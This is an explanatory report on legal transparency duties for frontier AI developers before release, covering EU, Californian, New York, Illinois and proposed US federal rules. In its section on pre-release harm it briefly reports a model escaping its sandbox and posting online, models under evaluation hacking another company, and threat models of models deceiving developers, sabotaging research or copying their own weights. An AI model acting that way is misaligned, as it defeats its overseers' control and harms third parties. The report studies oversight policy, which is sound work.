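# Transparency duties for frontier AI developers before release: reasons, technical compliance and cost

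## How a frontier model is made and which laws ask for disclosure

Transparency duties for frontier AI developers are legal requirements to disclose how a company builds, tests and safeguards its most capable AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, and legislators usually identify one by the amount of computation used to train it. Some duties are due at release, when anyone outside the company first gets access to the model. Others can be due earlier, while the developer is planning, training or testing the model, or using it in-house. These early-stage duties are recent. The first in the United States came from an executive order in October 2023 and lasted less than fifteen months. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require frontier developers to make disclosures. Members of Congress have argued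 since at least 2025 over whether federal law should override state AI laws.

### The stages of development

These laws measure a model by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to produce it. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is a total, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations per second would need roughly 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, the figure in California's law, and 100,000 such chips would need about twelve days.

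To budget for a large model, the developer trains a series of small ones, fits a curve to how their error falls as compute and data grow, and extrapolates to choose the large model's size. It then reserves chips, often in data centres that it or a cloud company began building a year or more earlier. By then it knows roughly how much compute the training run will take, when the run will start and how good it expects the model to be. Outsiders can see building sites, power contracts and chip orders, but they cannot tell from these how much of the capacity will go to a new model and how much to serving existing customers.

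Meanwhile the developer collects data: text, code and images from the web, licensed archives, material from contractors, and the output of earlier models. Engineers remove duplicates, low-quality material and sometimes hazardous material, such as detailed virology. The engineers know which sources and filters they used, but outsiders have at most a summary. If the model later does poorly on a test of hazardous knowledge, outsiders can't tell whether the filters worked or the test failed to draw the knowledge out.

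In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across trillions of them, while software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The run takes weeks or months, and the company can carry it out without anyone outside knowing. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. They can restart from a checkpoint after a hardware fault, or use it to test the partly trained model on chemistry questions or programming tasks.

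A pretrained model can continue text, but it does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks until it has gone through post-training. In this stage, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The same methods teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from post-training, so a test of the pretrained checkpoint can badly understate what the finished model can do. Only the developer knows which behaviour received high scores and how often the model got them without doing the task.

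Before release, staff and sometimes invited outsiders test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or break into computer systems, and whether its safeguards hold. They usually judge the results against the company's safety framework, a written account of how it assesses severe risks, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches one. The results go into a model report, which companies often publish in some version as a system card. A low score on a dangerous task means little without an account of how hard the testers tried to make the model succeed. The government sees part of this work before release, through agreements that let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules.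 Everyone else sees only what the developer chooses or is legally required to publish.

Employees usually get a new model before customers do. They use it to write code and run experiments, including experiments towards its successor, and the developer may never release it. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists. In a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups complained that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

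Once a model is released, independent researchers can query it and measure what it does, but they still cannot see how it was made. Developers also differ in how widely they release their models. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own, according to CSIS. Other developers publish their models' weights and cannot recall them afterwards. After releasing a model, developers continue to retrain it, add tools and alter safeguards, often without changing its name. Users who notice a difference in behaviour have no version history to check it against.

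In practice the stages overlap. Staff may use one checkpoint while post-training continues on another, and a developer can build several released models from a single pretrained one. Legislators who want to attach a duty to "training" or to "a new model" therefore have to choose a trigger, the event or measurement that makes the duty apply.

### Transparency, licensing and safety standards

A transparency duty requires a developer to disclose information to the public, a regulator or an auditor. A developer that truthfully reports an alarming test result has complied with the duty. Licensing would require the developer to get permission before training or releasing the model. A safety standard would require the model, or the developer's precautions, to reach a set level of safety, regardless of what the developer had disclosed.

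All three have had supporters. OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023. After the Mythos release, the White House briefly explored something close to licensing. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a process in which models would be released only once "proven safe". In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for only a voluntary scheme, in which companies may give the government access to models before release. That same month, according to CSIS, the government used an export control directive to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. So the government can restrict who uses a developer's model even without a licensing law.

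People who want to start with mandated transparency, such as John Bailey in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), argue that prescriptive rules cannot keep pace with the technology. ARI and its co-signatories argue that transparency will keep falling short unless Congress pairs it with binding standards, which the government, not the companies, should set. They also want independent audits before a company deploys a model, whether internally or externally.

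Some of these laws regulate more than disclosure. California lets each large developer write its own safety framework, but a developer that departs from its published framework breaks the law. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks as well as document them.

### The instruments

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial mobilisation, to make companies report to the Commerce Department on current and planned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the security of model weights and the results of safety tests. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalised it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

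Leading AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS counts 20 signatories. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and no regulator enforces them. Their main legacy is the safety framework, which legislators later made a legal duty.

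**The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice.** The Act is a binding regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties fall on providers of systemic-risk models, which are those with high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

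Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The act took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, SB 53 is narrower than the EU's law but more open in one respect, because developers must post their frameworks publicly rather than submit them to regulators. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the design as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they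 wait. SB 53 lets companies devise their own precautions, gives public bodies the means to check their claims, and provides evidence for later laws.

New York's legislature passed the **Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act** in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiations that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The June bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones; the final version lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million. The first version also required outside evaluation, but CSIS reports that this requirement was dropped after fierce opposition.

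Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. Like the California and New York laws, it requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, but it adds a major requirement that they submit to third-party evaluation. Those two states only require developers to disclose whether they used a third-party evaluator. Michigan legislators have also proposed mandatory evaluation, but their bill is far from passing.

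CSIS compared nine such frameworks, including unenacted bills and a proposal by Anthropic, and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The frameworks differ in whom and what they cover. The American texts concentrate on catastrophes, with thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The newer state bills no longer require developers to be able to shut a model down, which was among the most disputed parts of SB 1047.

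### Federal law in December 2026

No federal statute yet sets disclosure duties specific to frontier models. The Trump administration has instead tried to restrain the states. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. Such an order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override state law through preemption, either by passing a valid law that conflicts with it or by barring states from legislating on a subject entirely. In mid-2025 Congress discussed a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and then dropped the idea, as CSIS recounts. Those drafting federal proposals have since been as divided over preemption as over the safety rules.

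On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) sets out the terms. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, which would also cover the risks of internal use, or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. For three years the states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, though they could still regulate its use and deployment. A duty to report on a training run clearly regulates development, so the restriction would affect early disclosure. Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois laws as "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version, but the draft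 itself does not distinguish this from preemption. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, objected that the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling.

Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin followed on 23 July with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Trahan co-sponsored. Its requirements would scale with the developer's size and include model reports, independent audits and incident reports. According to the sponsors' summary, as relayed in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), one aim is to replace a patchwork of state regulations with uniform national standards. That suggests the bill would displace the three state laws, though a statement of purpose does not settle how much of each would survive. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee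 by 17 September and that none had reached the House floor.

The Senate negotiators' draft went beyond transparency. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises Reuters reporting, says the draft would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could contest the decision in federal court. This stops short of licensing, because a developer could release a model unless the government stepped in. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could also demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. The draft would override state AI laws. The talks stalled at the end of September with no text published.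 Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

The newest House plan would leave state law in place. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act that includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The three representatives are taking comments on the bill's text, which is still to come.

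Any of these proposals that has not become law when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then hold both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the change, even if a federal standard becomes more likely. Until Congress acts, a developer has to follow the state statutes and, if it sells in Europe, the AI Act.

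## Which disclosure duties begin before release

An early-stage duty is a legal disclosure duty that can fall due before a developer releases the model. To identify one, a reader needs to know what triggers the duty, when the disclosure is due and who receives it. The trigger alone is not enough, because a law can bind a company from the first day of training and still let it disclose nothing until release.

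A disclosure duty begins before release if a developer could break the law by staying silent while nobody outside the company has the model. By this test, SB 53's transparency report is a release duty. A frontier developer in California must publish the report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. It cannot be in breach for failing to publish before release, and if it never releases the model, the report never falls due.

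A duty to do something also differs from a duty to disclose it. For example, the EU AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies throughout a model's lifecycle, which begins with the large pretraining run according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A provider can therefore be required to test a model for months before it has to report the results to anyone.

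### Notifying the European Commission

*Article 52* of the EU AI Act sets the earliest deadline now in force. The provider of a model with high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks run from the day the model meets the requirement or, if sooner, the day "it becomes known that it will be met". In practice, they usually start when the provider knows that its training compute will pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

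Recital 112, in the Act's preamble, explains the forward-looking wording. Training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so providers are "able to know if their model would meet the threshold" before training ends. According to the recital, early notice also lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prepare for their arrival. Early notice matters most when a developer intends to publish the weights, because the Act's obligations are harder to carry out once the weights are public.

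Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider should estimate its total training compute before it starts the large pretraining run, since it plans and allocates compute before then. If the estimate is over the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, so the notice is due no later than two weeks after the run starts. If the provider makes its estimate a month ahead, the notice is due about two weeks before the run. A provider whose estimate is under the threshold should keep tracking its actual and expected compute, during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total is going to pass the threshold.

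The notice can be very short. The Commission asks for the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the provider calculated it. The guidelines do not list the start date, the training data or the model's expected abilities among the required contents.

A provider that wants to avoid the systemic-risk label has to reveal far more. Article 52 lets it argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, but the provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission expects the argument to include achieved or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises adding the architecture, the number of parameters, the data processing and the tools the model is likely to use. The provider cannot rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to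 reduce. The provider's duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model as one with systemic risk and fine the provider for the omission. The public does not see the notices. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, but Article 52 sets no specific deadline for adding a new model.

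The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change the notification rule in Article 52. The Official Journal text on EUR-Lex contains no amendments to the articles between 50 and 56. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the whole Act, also shows no changes to Article 52.

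A developer's best argument against so early a deadline is that, under the same marked-up text, it owes no notice until release. Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models in research, development or prototyping before that point, and its definition of a "provider" is someone who develops a model and places it on the market.

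But on that reading, the words "it becomes known that it will be met" would cover only models that a provider is still training after putting them on sale, whereas recital 112 is about developers who have not finished training. The Commission's interpretation is therefore the stronger one for a model that the developer intends to sell in Europe, though it is much weaker for one that the developer means to keep in-house or sell only elsewhere. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

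### The Code of Practice timetable

A company that has signed the Code of Practice must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and in any case at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. It must then give the AI Office access to the framework within five business days of confirming it, and to each updated version within five business days of the update.

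Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a developer estimates that its next model will take 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It plans to start pretraining on 1 March and release the model in Europe on 1 September. Its notice is due by 15 February, two weeks before training starts. If it sends the notice that day, it must confirm its framework by 15 March and share it by 22 March, three weeks into the run. A company that already has a framework for earlier models will have little to do except check that it still fits the new one.

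The framework mostly describes methods, but it also contains a forecast. Signatories sort risks into tiers and must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. The AI Office can therefore learn, for example, that a company expects to have a model with much more dangerous biological knowledge within a year, even if the company has not yet planned the training run.

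By contrast, signatories do not have to give the AI Office the model report until they place the model on the market. They can take up to 15 business days longer if they submit an interim report and the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith. In the example, the AI Office would know of the model from February but might not receive the full report until 22 September, three weeks after customers got access.

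A company that declines to sign the Code of Practice, as Meta did in July 2025, must still give the Article 52 notice but is not bound by the other deadlines in this timetable.

### The state laws

In California, disclosure duties can begin when training starts. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or "initiated the training of", a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations to train it. A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is also a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework, with no grace period. It must then review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

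A developer can also become subject to the duty without training a new model, because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year's figure. A start-up that trained a frontier model in 2026 and had revenue above $500 million that year becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 leaves some doubt about whether a company needs a framework during its first frontier training run. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a run that is one-tenth complete has not produced such a model. A newcomer could therefore argue that it has no frontier models yet for a framework to cover. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would make the words "initiated" and "intends" in the law pointless. Established companies have already trained frontier models, so they owe a framework whatever they do next.

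The framework need not mention any particular training run, so readers cannot tell from it whether the company is training a model now. Of the duties in force in December 2026, only the EU notice requirement makes a developer tell an authority that a particular model is coming. California also requires periodic summaries of risks from internal use and reports of critical safety incidents, and both can be due before a model is released.

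New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers will have to file disclosures, and large frontier developers must publish and follow frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act and enforce them. The department could use that power to settle questions of timing.

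New York's duties may begin later than California's for a company training its first frontier model. Another legal summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describes a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model and does not mention starting to train one. If the statute is as narrow as this summary, the company would have no duties under the RAISE Act until its training run had used enough compute to meet that definition. California would require a framework before then if the company's revenue were high enough.

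Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Duties from that date include a disclosure to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but large developers do not owe a framework or an audit until 1 January 2028. The Illinois transparency report, like California's, is tied to a model's release. The law firm Clark Hill lists its basic contents as the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and contact details, none of which concerns training. So for a training run that starts and ends in 2027, Illinois adds no framework deadline to those of California and New York.

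| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Can fall due before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 52 notice | Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or the provider knows that it will | Without delay, two weeks at most | European Commission | Yes |
| EU Code: safety framework | The Article 52 notice | Confirm within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release; share within five business days | AI Office | Yes |
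| EU Code: model report | Release in the EU | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | No |
| California: safety framework | Becoming a large frontier developer, possibly on the first day of training | At once; yearly review; 30 days to publish material changes | Public | Yes |
| California: transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at release | Public | No |
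| New York: safety framework | Being a large frontier developer | From 1 January 2027 | Public | Yes |
| Illinois: safety framework | Being a large frontier developer | From 1 January 2028 | Public | Yes |
| Illinois: transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at release, from 1 January 2027 | Public | No |

### The federal reports proposed in 2024

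None of the state laws requires a company to report its next training run. The federal government nearly did under Executive Order 14110. On 11 September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports.

Under the proposal, any US company or individual carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations, or planning to start one within six months, would have had to notify the bureau every quarter. Reports would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The proposal also covered anyone who acquired, or planned to acquire, a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second. The bureau would therefore have learned about some hardware before its owner had decided which model to train on it.

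The quarterly notice was only the opening step. The bureau would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. They were to cover:

- current and planned training, and the physical and digital security of the training process
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully
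- other matters of safety, reliability or national security

A company that filed a report and then had no more large runs would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

Fixed reporting dates avoid a weakness of Article 52. To enforce the EU deadline, the Commission may have to establish when a company learned that a model would pass the threshold, and the evidence is in the company's own planning documents. The bureau would only have had to establish whether a plan existed on the reporting date. But many of the plans it received would later have changed, because six months is a long time in this industry. The bureau took comments until 11 October 2024, but the proposal went no further after the executive order was revoked.

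### Three difficult cases

A developer might plan to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP for worldwide release, then abandon the run after 8 × 10^25. On the Commission's reading, it owed the Article 52 notice once it had estimated the training compute, and abandoning the run does not remove that duty. It would owe no model report, because the model never reaches the market. The notification procedure in the guidelines has no step for telling the Commission that training has stopped, so the AI Office could keep expecting the model.

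In California, the company became a frontier developer when it started the run. Once it abandons the run, it has neither used nor intends to use 10^26 operations, so it appears to drop out of the definition unless it has another frontier model. It never owes a transparency report. If it stopped because test results alarmed its staff, neither the EU notice nor California's framework duty requires it to disclose the reason, though the incident rules might. Under the 2024 proposal, the bureau would have noticed the missing run at the next quarterly report and could have asked what happened.

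A model can pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold through later fine-tuning. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it, and later decides on a round of reinforcement learning that will bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after pretraining as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that the total will pass 10^25. The notice comes after the model's first release, though probably before customers get the improved version. The Article 52 duty still counts as early-stage, since the definition covers any duty that *can* fall due before release.

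The rule changes when a different company does the fine-tuning. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), that company becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and its obligations then cover only the modification. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. California also counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold, so a company can become a frontier developer when it begins a round of post-training that it intends to take the total past 10^26 FLOP.

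A company may have reserved tens of thousands of chips from next spring but not started training. In the EU, the reservation alone triggers no disclosure duty, since the company may want the chips for serving customers or may not have decided what to train. But once it has a particular model in mind and estimates that training will take more than 10^25 FLOP, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, even if the chips are still idle. A company could delay its notice by putting off a formal estimate, but it would not gain much, because the Commission expects the estimate before the run starts.

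In California, a newcomer becomes a frontier developer only when it starts training, so booking compute does not trigger the duties. The 2024 proposal would have covered developers that planned to start a training run within six months.

### A delay announced by choice

Anthropic was in much the same position in November 2026, with a large training run planned but not yet started. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the relevant paragraph on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and it particularly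 wanted to improve the protection of its model weights. Amodei wrote that the decision was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one.

None of the early-stage duties would have given the public this information. If Anthropic had estimated the run at more than 10^25 FLOP and planned to sell the model in Europe, the Commission's procedure required a notice within two weeks of the estimate, even if the run was postponed. The notice would have included a compute figure, but not necessarily the start date or the reasons for changing it. California's framework duty would have produced neither. If the 2024 proposal had become law, a run planned for November would have appeared in the July report, provided the plan existed by then, and the bureau could have asked about the delay in January.

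Amodei's paragraph, by contrast, gives no compute figure or test result and does not explain how the company's alignment work fell short. Readers have to take the original November date on trust. They also cannot compare Anthropic with its competitors, which did not have to announce whether they had postponed, started or finished a run.

The announcement also served to support Amodei's proposed principles for federal legislation, which include a slower pace at the frontier. His essay presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a sign that the company believes in those principles. A company has good reason to publicise a burdensome precaution it has taken, and to keep quiet about one it skipped in order to start sooner. Voluntary disclosure will therefore tend to come from companies with good news to report.

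California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that falsely claimed to have delayed a release for safety reasons could therefore face a penalty, even though no law required it to mention a delay.

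## The argument for disclosure before release, and the objections

Anthropic was free to keep its delay to itself. The case for making developers disclose such things, and for making them do so before release, rests on five premises:

1. A model can cause serious harm before release, through theft, in-house use or failed containment.
2. Governments and outside evaluators need more lead time than a release announcement gives them.
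3. The developer already holds the relevant information when it plans the training run.
4. Duties tied to release come too late and create bad incentives.
5. The benefits of early disclosure outweigh the burden and the risks.

A supporter does not need all five premises. Someone who thinks unreleased models are harmless can still want governments to have time to prepare for released ones. But every version of the argument needs the last premise, because danger before release does not justify a disclosure that does more harm than good.

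### Harm before release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), an essay by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, describes three dangers. Thieves could steal the weights and misuse the model. Employees could misuse it in secret. The model could also pursue goals that nobody gave it and sabotage research or copy its own weights to computers outside the company. Tests just before release come too late to prevent any of this if staff have already been using the model for months. METR adds that training is harder to undo than release. Withdrawing a model from customers or staff stops them from misusing it, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as the company keeps them.

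Models have already escaped containment before release. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused a pre-release model after the model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and posted to GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). A day later, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

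Even so, most of the known harm from AI has come from released products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an international panel that found clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations. The panel considered the evidence unclear but growing for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The report came out in June 2025, a year before the OpenAI incidents.

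Bommasani and colleagues reply that governments need not wait for a harm to happen. People can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode, and biosecurity rules cover laboratory research whether or not anything leaves the laboratory. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that a released product generates user reports, press coverage and outside research, while an internal model generates none. Released products would therefore dominate the record even if internal models were just as dangerous. This weakens the objection, but it is not evidence that internal models are just as dangerous.

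METR concedes that testing before release would be the right focus if most of the risk came from malicious customers or mass adoption, as it does with cars and toys. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains why general-purpose models may differ. Software that ranks job applicants endangers people when an employer uses it, whereas the model underneath may pose a risk during training, if it learns to deceive its developers or get around their safeguards. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the main argument for regulating the uses of AI instead of the models is that it leaves developers free to experiment, but rules about customers' uses do not apply to a model while it has no customers.

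### Lead time

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, starts from the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to assess risks before and during training. Until recently, Belfield writes, governments first heard of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. This leaves them always catching up, and they may overreact when they do. With notice of a training run, evaluators could have staff ready when it ends. National cyber agencies could help protect the data and the computing cluster from spies and saboteurs. Police forces, schools and job centres could prepare for the model's effects.

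An evaluator mostly needs a date, while a cyber agency needs to know about a training run before it starts, so a release announcement comes too late for it. A school needs to know what the model will be able to do, and a training plan gives only a rough idea of that. The argument from lead time is therefore strongest for security and testing. But the US government already tests some companies' models before release under voluntary agreements, so early notice would mainly help it to plan.

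Belfield also expects early reports to make companies easier to check. The length of a training run, its compute, the size of its dataset and the expected capability should be roughly consistent. If a company reports an enormous run but predicts a mediocre model, officials can ask why. After release, they can check whether the company used the evaluators it had named and gave them as many weeks as it had promised.

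Training plans change, so a report can become outdated. An evaluator who had scheduled staff around Anthropic's November run would have had to reschedule them in the new year. But a delay gives everyone more time, so it does less harm than a run that starts early or a model that turns out more capable than its developer expected. A duty to correct the report would address much of this, and the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have replaced an outdated plan within about three months. The objection is stronger against a single notice, such as the one the EU requires, when officials have no later way to learn that the developer has abandoned the run.

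Lead time also does not help an agency that cannot use it. Several people who commented on a draft of the California report doubted that the state had the technical expertise to regulate AI, and a few were pessimistic that meaningful oversight was possible. Bommasani and colleagues generally prefer public disclosure, partly because journalists, academics and civil society groups often find harms before governments do. But public disclosure is least available before training, when companies have most reason to ask for confidentiality. A better answer to the concern about expertise is that few companies train frontier models and an early notice can be short. An official can read a compute figure and a start date in a minute, but judging a forecast of biological capabilities takes a specialist, and an agency without one gains little from the forecast.

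### What the developer knows in advance

According to Belfield, companies already have everything an early report would contain. They know when, where and how they will train the model, and they need predictions of its capability to keep their Seoul commitments. Bommasani and colleagues are more cautious because different facts become measurable at different times. Developers budget compute before training, but they can evaluate the model only once it exists and measure its effects on society only after release.

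Capability is the difficult item. The curves that developers fit when they budget a run predict the model's overall error fairly well, but its performance on particular tasks is harder to forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes the favourable case, in which performance follows a roughly straight line:

y ≈ a + b·f(x)

Here y is the score on a task, x is the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text), and f is a function that only rises or only falls. The developer estimates a and b from small models and extends the line to the large one. But some abilities appear abruptly above a certain scale, and some scores fall before they rise. In those cases, the developer can't reliably predict the large model's score from a line that fits the small ones. Lourie and colleagues found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, according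 to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026).

Researchers disagree about how far better methods can help. *Small-Scale Experiments* finds that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even ones nobody could have predicted. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a contrary result, that models with nearly identical error differed substantially on tasks. Even if the first finding is right, it helps least at the frontier, where there may be no earlier model with the same perplexity to compare. Research reviewed in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) shows that forecasts from compute can work well under controlled conditions. But post-training makes models of similar compute vary widely.

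The developer is still better placed than anyone else to forecast what a model will do. Most forecasting methods need a family of models of different sizes, or scores from many other models, and a developer trains such a family when it plans a large run. Belfield accepts that surprises will happen, so he also wants companies to disclose how they will watch for them during training. A forecast could give a range and the chance of crossing a risk threshold, and staff could update it as they test checkpoints. The law would have to punish companies for misstating what they expected, not for being wrong, because otherwise they would protect themselves by predicting every possible outcome.

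### Why not wait for release?

The fullest case against tying report deadlines to releases is Greenblatt's *Attaching requirements to model releases has serious downsides*, an August 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Companies often rush to release models, and releases are already complicated. If the law makes a report a condition of release, managers will want it on time whatever its quality, so staff will write it hastily and safety researchers will lose time they could have used better.

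The digital-rights group CDT (2025) likewise wrote that the more revenue a model can earn, the more it costs a company to delay it for the sake of transparency. CDT cited a news report that Google had broken a 2023 promise to publish reports on all significant new models.

Greenblatt also believes that most of the risk probably comes from internal use. If so, a report at release comes after the danger has begun. A law built around release may also encourage people to think unreleased models are safe, and it gives a company with an alarming model a reason to keep it in-house, where the duty doesn't apply.

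Greenblatt thinks that moving the deadline to the start of internal use, or of training, would make the rush worse, because the company's own engineers would be waiting for the paperwork, or its reserved chips would sit idle. The rules would also become more intricate as companies found more complicated ways to train and adopt models, and companies would resist disclosing unreleased models.

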